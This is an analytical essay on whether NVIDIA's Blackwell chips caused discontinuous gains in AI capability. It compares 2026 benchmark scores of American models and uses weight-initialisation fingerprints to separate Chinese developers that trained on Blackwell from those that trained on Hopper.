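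The same analysis explains why OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Developers had previously spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on later training, so they could increase later training many times over while adding little to total compute. Doing this on a very large model would have required more experiments, training tasks and time, while competitors were releasing better models.

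### Did reasoning fill a gap left by late chips?

Baker accepts that reasoning methods drove the progress of 2024 and 2025, but sees them as a stopgap until Blackwell chips were available for pretraining. He says in the interview transcribed by Versolexis that without these methods there would have been no progress from mid-2024 until Gemini 3.

The best non-reasoning score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, faster than in the previous year, so "no progress" is too strong. Some of those models may have benefited from reinforcement learning, but GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 show that developers could still scale up pretraining on Hoppers. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead by almost 3 points but was about a month behind the trend for reasoning models, so it does not stand out as the end of a period without progress.

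Baker's claim about the size of training runs is better supported. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOPs would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them for users and experiments. Either earlier Blackwell deliveries or more Hoppers would have eased that shortage. The other reason was that reasoning methods produced much larger gains from the available chips.

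Faster chips may also have made reasoning models affordable, although A100s could probably have handled the final training run for the first ones. If o1's additional training used 30 per cent of GPT-4o's estimated compute, 12,000 A100s, less than half the number in GPT-4's cluster, could have supplied it in three months at 40 per cent utilisation. Generating attempts at problems uses chips less efficiently, so the run could have needed several times as many, but that was still within reach of a company with OpenAI's resources.

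There is a stronger case that hardware mattered before and after that run. Researchers had to try many methods to find one that worked, and cheaper computing let them try more. tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining compute, so o1 depended on years of growth in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning then grew rapidly. xAI may have used as much compute on it for Grok 4 as on pretraining, and Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 246 million H100-hours in total. Doing that work in the same time on A100s would have taken about three times as many chips. Hopper therefore probably helped sustain the faster trend, even if it did not start it.

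### What so few transitions can reveal

NVIDIA's customers changed chips only twice in this period, and the ECI has no scores from before the first change. The second change coincided with a large increase in spending. GPT-4's training run cost about $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity, and Grok 4's cost about $490 million. Compute rose 24-fold between the two models while cost rose 12-fold, so each dollar bought about twice as much computing, and a comparison of the two reflects xAI's larger budget more than the H100.

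The scores are also too scattered to reveal a moderate effect. In January 2024, the 90 per cent prediction interval for a new non-reasoning record extended about 6 points either side of the trend, equal to 11 months of progress. Scores rose by 10 to 12 points per tenfold increase in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5, a rate that overstates the effect of compute alone. At that rate, Hopper's 3.2-fold gain in BF16 speed would add no more than about 5 or 6 points, even if a developer replaced all its chips at once, so a real effect could be hidden by the scatter.

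A jump equal to a year or more of progress after each new chip would be much harder to miss, and no jump of that size in the record coincides with a change of chip. This is evidence against the claim that every hardware generation brings a leap. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about Blackwell, because the move from A100s to H100s kept the same small eight-chip domain.

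## Models trained on Blackwell and on rival chips in 2026

The models of 2026 are a more direct test of the narrower claim about Blackwell. OpenAI moved its training to 72-chip Blackwell racks, while Google kept using TPUs and Anthropic relied heavily on Amazon's Trainium chips. Gavin Baker and Vladimir Nesov had also predicted that the new hardware would matter.

### Baker's and Nesov's forecasts

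In the podcast interview of late 2025, Baker predicted that xAI would release the first model trained on Blackwell and that models would make large jumps by the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI appears to have released a Blackwell-trained model before xAI did. NVIDIA says OpenAI used both Hoppers and GB200 racks for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and only GB200 racks to train and serve GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026. xAI's Grok 4.20 came out 12 days later and scored 152.1 on the ECI, four points below GPT-5.3-Codex.

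xAI trailed the frontier in August 2026, and a shortage of chips does not explain why. Its Colossus 2 site probably had about 100,000 Blackwells running at the end of 2025, roughly as many as OpenAI later used to pretrain GPT-6 Astra. xAI's best model in August, Grok 4.6, scored 156.2, a level that Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier had reached in January. Grok 5 had not appeared in the index by the start of September.

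Baker's second prediction is harder to judge, because people can disagree about what counts as a large jump. Two models set new records in the second quarter, GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos Preview that quarter, but only to selected organisations. Probably none of the three was more than about four months ahead of the pre-Blackwell trend in general capability.

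Nesov expected the size of flagship models to follow the amount of memory in a scale-up domain. Because Google and Anthropic already had access to large TPU and Trainium domains, Nesov expected them to lead until OpenAI had enough NVL72 racks. The outcome was mixed. Google took the ECI record with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 but lost it to GPT-5.2 Pro after 23 days. OpenAI then held the record for six months, until Fable 5 took it.

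That does not refute Nesov's forecast, because OpenAI may already have had enough racks by December. The index also has no general score for Mythos Preview, which may have been the strongest model from April. The forecast was also about model size, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

Google's results fit the memory argument less well. Its Ironwood pods have far more memory than NVIDIA's racks, but Google's best model in August, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was five points behind Fable 5. Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper line, and the company had not released a larger model since February. Google had room for a very large model but evidently did not have one ready to sell.

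### OpenAI's models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6

Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year includes models from the first half of 2026, so any jump they made would steepen the trend and look smaller against it. A fairer baseline uses only the eight reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and November 2025. A straight line through their scores rises by 12.6 points a year, or 1.05 a month. The table extends that line and compares it with the scores of OpenAI's later models, using Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026.

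| Model | Release | Chips | ECI | Earlier trend | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Hopper and GB200 | 155.1 | 153.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | GB200 | 156.2 | 155.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | – | 158.6 | 156.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | – | 161.7 | 158.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | – | 161.1 | 161.1 | 0 |

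NVIDIA's statement dates from February and covers only the first two models. OpenAI probably trained the other three on Blackwells too, since it had already used them to train GPT-5.3-Codex.

GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI trained wholly on Blackwell, was less than half a month ahead of schedule. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because NVIDIA does not distinguish pretraining from later stages of training. The model came out eight weeks after GPT-5.2 and combined its reasoning with the programming skills of a sister model. OpenAI may therefore have started from an existing base model and used the Blackwell racks mainly for reinforcement learning.

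GPT-5.5 Pro has the largest lead in the table, but its score is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from 159.0 to 164.9, which puts the model anywhere from half a month to six months ahead. The Pro versions also use more computation on each answer. The standard GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, almost exactly on the line.

Scores rose at about 17 points a year across the five models that set records between December 2025 and June 2026, a third faster than across the eight record-setting models before them. As of the September data, no model had beaten Fable 5 in almost three months. With so few models, it is hard to tell a short acceleration followed by a pause from ordinary scatter.

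### GPT-6 Astra, the first very large Blackwell run

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a better test of Baker's argument because OpenAI used Blackwell for a very large pretraining run. 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, for the Chinese business news site Yicai, that OpenAI's research vice-president, Aidan Clark, called it the company's largest training project and the first time it had pretrained a model on more than 100,000 GPUs, at its Stargate site in Texas. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Huang identified the chips as Grace Blackwells and said 400,000 more were coming.

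The model came out about 17 months after complete GB200 racks began shipping. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports that the model's training data extend to April 2026, so at least part of the training happened that month or later. Baker's timetable was therefore about a quarter too early for the first frontier model known to have come from such a run.

GPT-4.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI may have trained it on nearly the same number of chips. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate is 100,000 H100s, and each GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in BF16. In three months at 40 per cent utilisation, the H100s would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOPs and the GB200s about 8 × 10^26.

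Astra's first ECI score was 28 points higher than GPT-4.5's. At the earlier rate of 10 to 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, 2.5 times the compute would add four or five points. A fivefold increase, which would require FP4 on the new chips and FP8 on the old ones, would add only seven or eight. Most of the gain must have come from other sources, including reasoning methods, which GPT-4.5 lacked. When GPT-4.5 came out, the trend for reasoning models was already six points above its score.

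The size of the cluster also weakens Baker's claim that pretraining had to wait for Blackwell. 100,000 GB200s have the same BF16 speed as 250,000 H100s, only a quarter more than the 200,000 Hoppers Baker thought could work together. A job that took the GB200s three months would have taken those Hoppers less than four months.

### How far Astra departed from the trend

Epoch AI first gave Astra a score of 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, as Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports. Epoch AI's own trend line, calculated two days before the release, predicted 165.3 for that date. With a slope of 14 points a year, or 1.17 a month, the discontinuity formula gives

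J = (166 − 165.3) / 1.17 = 0.6 months

The two figures come from slightly different versions of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1 points in the data behind the trend line and 162 when Epoch AI first scored Astra. If every recent score rose by about a point, Astra was about a week behind the trend line. The same correction would put Astra about two months ahead of the slower pre-Blackwell trend, which predicts 163.1 points.

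On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra's score had risen again, to 169. Fable 5.1's score had meanwhile risen from 164 to 166, so only one of Astra's three extra points was a gain on its rival. Adding that point puts J between about half a month and three months, depending on the trend line. Subtracting the September trends from the October score without any correction would give three to six months, but much of that lead would come from re-estimating the scale.

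All these values are small compared with the scatter in the index. Epoch AI's 90 per cent prediction interval for early September ran from 162.0 to 170.8, so even a score of 169 was within it.

The overall score hides large differences between tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results, in per cent except for the last row:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
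| FrontierMath Tier 4 (advanced mathematics) | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6 | 22.4 | 52.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.1 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96.0 | 94.6 | 93.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra nearly tripled its predecessor's score on Terminal-Bench Science. It gained only 0.3 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests much as the ECI does, and stayed behind Fable 5.1. Lee found the same unevenness within the ECI, where Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

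The largest apparent gain was on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models learn to navigate unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 99.9 per cent, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". The comparison is not exact because OpenAI ran Astra with two changed settings, though it says these do not specifically target the test.

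Sharp improvements on a single test can also happen over several releases. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that requires long-term planning. Mantell and Stewart report that, in six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, models are still far behind top human players, who win an estimated 85 per cent of games. Astra won 17 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 per cent.

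### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, is the clearest departure from trend in the 2026 record. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic measured the model on its own version of the index, introduced in the model's safety evaluations. According to a profile of Epoch AI, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public and private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

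Anthropic compared the rate of progress after a chosen breakpoint with the rate before it. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on the breakpoint. This range looks alarming, but the same jump can produce very different ratios. If progress runs at k times its old rate for τ months, the lead over the old trend is

J = (k − 1) × τ

If a model is four months ahead, the ratio k is 1.86 when the breakpoint is 4.7 months before the model's release and 4.28 when it is 1.2 months before. A high ratio may therefore mean only that the analyst started measuring shortly before a strong model came out.

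The public index gives a rough estimate of the actual lead. If Mythos Preview was already as capable in April as Fable 5 was in June, it would have scored about 162.5, putting it two to four months ahead, depending on the trend line. This estimate is probably too high, since Anthropic had two more months to improve Fable 5.

Mythos Preview had a larger lead in cybersecurity. Epoch AI judged it to be about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them less clear. Mythos Preview scored 165 on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 in March. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 162 in the same month as Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

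Anthropic later made this class of model generally available. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

The model's parameter count is unconfirmed and there is no list of its training chips, so price is the best public clue to its size. Fable 5.2, released in November, costs $40 per million output tokens and Astra costs $50, while GPT-4.5 cost $150. If the new models are at least as large as GPT-4.5, the companies must have become much better at serving large models. Larger memory domains could have helped, but so could better software, sparser models or lower profit margins.

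The Blackwell claim depends partly on which chips Anthropic used to train the Mythos models. In 2025 Anthropic's largest known site used Trainium2, which also has a large scale-up domain. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on such systems or on TPUs, a jump in capability would support Nesov's argument about memory but show that a developer did not need Blackwell to achieve that jump.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI compared

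The next table gives each developer's best ECI score at three dates. The first two columns use the 1 September data. The third comes from Mantell and Stewart and uses a revised scale, so it is best to compare its scores only with each other.

| Developer | End of November 2025 | End of August 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.3 | 161.7 | 169 |
| Anthropic | 150.0 | 162.5 | 169 |
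| Google | 153.1 | 157.1 | 166 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic started almost level, each gained 11 to 12 points in nine months, and were level in October, when Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. OpenAI moved its training to Blackwell in this period, while Anthropic used a more varied set of chips. If Blackwell had removed a bottleneck that only NVIDIA's customers faced, OpenAI should have gained on Anthropic, but it did not. Anthropic may also have used some Blackwells, which would weaken the comparison.

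The tie continued into November. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were then the top two models on the ECI, according to Hong (2026), in an Epoch AI study of how well models handle real work.

Google's scores rose much less evenly. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September. Gemini 4 Argon, which reached selected partners on 30 September and the public on 13 October, scored 166. A nine-point gain in a month would equal almost eight months of normal progress, but Argon is a flagship and Flash is from the cheaper line.

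Google's previous flagship on the index, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 154.6 in February. Argon scored 11.4 points higher a little over seven months later, a rate of about 19 points a year. Part of that gain comes from the revised scale. If the revision added two points, as it did for Fable 5.1, the rate falls to about 15 points a year, close to the frontier's normal pace. Google had gone a long time without releasing a large model, so several months of progress appeared in one release.

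xAI had early access to a large number of Blackwells and gained less than OpenAI or Anthropic. It does not follow that the chips were useless to xAI, which also had to catch up in methods and data. But a developer with 100,000 of the new chips did not automatically reach the frontier, let alone jump ahead of it.

### METR's measurements

METR's time horizon is a second measure of progress, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Cotra (2026) describes its rapid rise at the start of the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours.

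The discontinuity formula also works for time horizons, with doublings in place of points. If time horizons double every four months, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, should have reached about 7.7 hours. Its estimated 12 hours is 0.64 doublings more, which puts it about two and a half months ahead of the trend. But METR's 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from two months behind the trend to a year ahead.

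The interval is so wide because the best models could already complete almost all of the test's tasks. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long these would take a person instead of timing someone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with a wider set of tests.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The steady-trend claim predicts such growth, but an interval as wide as the one Cotra describes could hide a jump of several months.

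Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its researchers found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave models real tasks from its own work. None of the six models in Hong's study met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that topped its index.

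This pattern suggests that recent progress came partly from reinforcement learning, which works best where software can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. If larger models alone had produced the gains, judgment might have improved more in line with other abilities. The evidence is not conclusive, because larger models may also make reinforcement learning work better.

### Possible causes of the 2026 gains

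Noise can explain part of the record. Astra's ECI rose three points between its first score and late October, equivalent to two and a half months of progress, although the model's release date and the chips behind it stayed the same. GPT-5.5 Pro's three-month lead is also within the uncertainty of its score. Noise is a poorer explanation for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's internal index and outside tests of the model's hacking ability both placed it ahead of earlier trends.

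Better training methods explain more of Astra's improvement. OpenAI credits the model to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and says it trained Astra specifically for professional work. Such training would produce large gains on some tests and small ones on others, as happened with Astra. On Artificial Analysis's (2026) test of factual knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate was 51 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its accuracy was only modestly higher. A much larger model would normally be expected to know many more facts, so this result suggests a change in training more than a large increase in size.

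AI assistance may have made that research faster. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. NVIDIA describes GPT-5.3-Codex as OpenAI's first coding model to help build itself. Models also improve the software that runs on the chips. Philippe Tillet, who leads OpenAI's work on serving models, says Astra can write high-performance code for NVIDIA hardware (Harris, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*).

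Faster research should steepen the trend rather than cause a single jump. On Ho and colleagues' scale, algorithms and data supply about 0.3 units of the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55. Doubling only that part would raise the total to 0.85, about one and a half times the earlier rate. The ECI records of early 2026 came about 1.3 times as fast as before, so faster research may have had some effect. But faster growth in compute could produce the same acceleration, and the models' judgment is still a weak point when they do research.

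Blackwell made large models faster to run. OpenAI's Ultrafast service, which runs on Blackwell, generates Astra's answers up to eight times as fast as the standard service. Similar speeds in reinforcement learning would shorten each round of training on long tasks. Harris credits OpenAI's software as well as the chips, so the eightfold figure does not measure the hardware's contribution alone.

The strongest sign that size itself mattered is Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 4.8 points higher, a gain that normally takes four months. Anthropic's methods are unlikely to have improved that much in 12 days, so a larger model is a natural explanation. OpenAI also released three versions of GPT-5.6 together, which presumably differ in size, and they scored two to three points apart.

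Anthropic then closed most of the gap without a new hardware generation. In July, less than seven weeks after Fable 5, its Opus 5 scored 161.6, compared with Fable 5's 162.5. By October, Opus 5.5 had reached 169, three points above Fable 5.1. If the Opus models are smaller, as their place in Anthropic's range suggests, better training made up for the difference in size within a few months.

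## Chinese developers that changed chips and those that did not

Chinese developers provide something close to a natural experiment, because export rules help determine which chips they train on. The United States bars exports of Blackwell chips to China, but some developers appear to have obtained them for their 2026 models, while others kept training on Hoppers.

Few developers say which chips they used. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that more than 40 per cent of the models it examined had no usable public information about their training chips. But many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which contain traces of the chip that generated their starting values. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used these traces to identify chips for Unemployment Labs' November 2026 study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA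 Blackwell*.

### How weights can identify a chip

Before training begins, software fills the model's weight tables with random numbers. A generator produces them from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. A GPU splits this work among many parallel threads, each with its own sequence of numbers.

Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains how the number of threads depends on the chip. For a large table, the software uses 2,048 threads for every processor core:

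| Chip | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

In simplified terms, each thread fills one position in the table, then takes another turn when all the others have finished. Position 270,337 therefore holds the second number from thread 1 on an H100, but the first number from thread 270,337 on a B200. From that position on, the two chips arrange the numbers differently even with the same seed.

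Programmers had already run into this effect. In *Why is torch.rand different on different devices for big indices*, a question on a software forum, a user compared an A100 with an RTX 3090, a gaming chip. With the same seed, the two chips produced identical numbers until just before position 125,952 and different ones just after it. That position matches the number of threads the 3090 runs, 1,536 on each of its 82 cores.

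Training changes most of the weights, but a few stay close to their starting values, such as those for words that never appeared in the training text. Others remain faintly correlated with their starting values. DePue searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced these traces of the starting values, then tested the result on weights left out of the search.

With about 6 trillion combinations to try, some will match by accident. Unemployment Labs expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result is above random variation. The strongest matches for the six models it linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method's results also agreed with the developer's account for all 24 models whose hardware was public.

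### Starting a model and training it

The fingerprint identifies the chip that generated a model's starting values. It only suggests which chip trained the model, because a developer can start on one system and continue on another. The 24 known cases make the inference reasonable. If they were a random sample, the fingerprint would probably match the training chip for more than 88 per cent of models. But the sample is not random, because a developer that wanted to hide its chips would not have disclosed them.

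Moonshot AI posted Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before its first Blackwell model. Kimi K2.7-Code is built on weights from the Hopper period, but a small part of it matches a B200 or B300, so Moonshot may have done some of the later training on Blackwells. Other models that match Hopper could also have had later training on Blackwells without any detectable sign of it, which would blur the comparison between the two groups.

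AMD's MI300X could also produce the Blackwell pattern, because it has the same thread layout if an operator sets it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. DePue ruled out the MI300X for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by examining 377 values that differ slightly between NVIDIA and AMD chips. The published weights matched the NVIDIA values in 363 cases and the AMD values in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but AMD is an unlikely explanation for them because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way.

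Other evidence points to Blackwell. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to high-end NVIDIA chips in Thailand. Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres, so evidence of Blackwell use does not prove that anyone smuggled chips into China. NVIDIA said the alleged smuggling for DeepSeek "seems far-fetched".

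### Four changes from Hopper to Blackwell

For each developer, the table lists the last model that matched Hopper and the first that matched Blackwell. The chip counts are Unemployment Labs' best estimates for each Blackwell run, but they are rough. The full range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips.

| Developer | Last Hopper match | First Blackwell match | Total parameters | Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
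| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 671 billion to 1.6 trillion | 2,000–2,500 |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | 671 billion to 284 billion | 1,000–1,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | – | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 124 billion to 560 billion | 1,100–1,650 |

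Ant released its two models about two months apart, but they differ in much more than the chip. inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante*, a model card from Ant's AI group, describes a medical model built on Ling-3.0-flash that uses 5.1 billion parameters per token. Ling-3.1-flash uses 25 billion, and inclusionAI's *Ling-3.1-flash* also mentions improvements to the architecture. If Ant trained both models on the same amount of text, the newer one needed about 4.9 times as much arithmetic. A GB200 is only 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Ant would also have needed about twice as much chip time, from more chips or a longer run.

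The two Ling projects probably also overlapped. Ant launched Ling-3.1-flash on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026). If it took two to three months to train, as DePue assumes, training began by the end of July, before Ling-3.0-flash came out. Ant was apparently training a small model on old chips and a large one on new chips, so comparing the two models does not show one project before and after a change of chips. MiniMax's two models are also two months apart, so comparing them may not show this either.

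The effect of chips is hard to isolate in DeepSeek's models because 16 months separate V3 from V4, and reasoning methods spread through the industry in that time. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a March 2025 update of V3 a score of 22 on its Intelligence Index, 13 points below the best proprietary model of the time. In June 2026, V4-Pro scored 51.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 60.2. DeepSeek gained about 30 points while the best American models gained about 25, so most of its progress was the kind developers were making on all types of chips.

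### Scores of the two groups

Unemployment Labs found that the newest readable models from Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper. The next table compares some of these developers with those that switched chips. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its index, so scores are comparable only within a row. The June scores come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), the August scores from the programmer Simon Willison (2026), and the October scores from 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

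| Scores from | Developers that switched to Blackwell | Developers whose readable models match Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | MiniMax-M3 54.7; DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51.5 | Qwen3.7 Max 56.6; Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro 53.8 |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (updated) 53 | GLM-5.2 53; Qwen 3.8 27B 52 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 46; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 32 | GLM-5.3 32 |

In June the developers that had switched chips were not ahead. The chips behind Qwen3.7 Max are unknown, but Xiaomi's model is enough to show this, because it beat V4-Pro with about a trillion parameters to V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion. In August a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters came within a point of an updated V4-Pro with roughly sixty times as many. Ling-3.1-flash did worse than either, scoring 41 in mid-October (凤凰网, *蚂蚁百灵开源Ling-3.1-flash*, 2026), shortly before the index's largest revision since January.

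Zhipu also kept pace in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 has the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's index.

These comparisons reflect how good the models were more than how much each developer improved. A proper test would subtract the Hopper group's gain from the Blackwell group's gain over the same months, but the revisions to the index and the uneven release dates rule out a precise calculation. Still, in all three months a model from a developer without Blackwell matched one from a developer that had it, which should have been rare if Blackwell were worth a year of progress.

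### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best candidate for a jump. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points below Claude Fable 5 (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that it ranked above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 came out in late May, so K3 was about two months behind the American frontier on this index. Epoch AI, using its own index, estimates that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and by at least four.

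Part of this lead over the usual schedule seems to come from the choice of tests. In October Artificial Analysis based 60 per cent of its index on private tests or hidden answers and gave more weight to agentic tasks. The gap between the best open model and the overall leader then grew from 3 points to 12. The best open model was Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot's models may have been further behind in July than the older index suggested.

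K3 was also well ahead of other Chinese models, including one trained on similar hardware. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls K3 a noticeable jump over GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro and K3 both match the GB200 or GB300, and DePue's estimates give them nearly the same number of chips. The difference between them must therefore come mostly from something other than chips, such as K3's larger size, Moonshot's methods and data, or three more months of work. The same advantages could also account for much of K3's lead over the models trained on Hopper.

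### Size, later training and distillation

Model size changed along with the chip in every case with known parameter counts, but DeepSeek's two models show that it need not have a large effect on scores. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which developers usually buy in eight-chip servers. V4-Pro matches the chips used in 72-chip racks and has more than five times as many parameters. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* puts a July update of V4-Flash one point behind GPT-5.6 Luna. The August update of V4-Pro was one point ahead of Luna, so the larger model and the larger domain together added about two points.

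DeepSeek improved V4-Flash between April and July by training the existing model further, so an index score from August reflects that training as well as the original pretraining run. A fingerprint cannot show which chips DeepSeek used for the later training.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, adds another difficulty because it gives the developer some of the benefit of the stronger model's compute. US officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. A September advisory from US security agencies, which The Next Web reported, named Alibaba as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the accusation covers both groups. If every developer learned from the same American models, their scores would tend to converge, and a real effect of the chips would be harder to see.

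Developers also did not receive Blackwells at random. A company that wants to train a model with trillions of parameters has more reason to seek out a 72-chip rack, and renting one takes more money. At about $70,000 per chip, the largest clusters in DePue's estimates would cost $150 million to $200 million to buy. A company that can get access to a cluster that size might have released a better model than its rivals on any hardware.

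Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", or large groups of specialised AI chips, rather than on Hopper or Blackwell. Unemployment Labs found no NVIDIA fingerprint in the model's weights. Such training is still unusual, and Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to serve models but rarely to pretrain large ones. LongCat-2.0 shows that a developer can complete such a run without NVIDIA chips, though it is unknown how much better or worse the model would have been if trained on Blackwells.

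### Chip design and amount of compute

The estimated size of the runs helps separate the effect of Blackwell's design from that of its extra arithmetic.

The arithmetic was within reach of older chips. At 35 per cent of their BF16 speed, 2,500 GB200s running for two and a half months would perform

2,500 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 × (6.6 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOPs

That is less than the estimated compute of GPT-4, and about a ninetieth of Nesov's estimate for frontier pretraining in 2026. Training in FP8 might double the compute. About 6,300 H100s could do the same work in the same time, and Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Even DePue's highest estimate for K3, 8,000 Blackwells, is equivalent to only 20,000 H100s.

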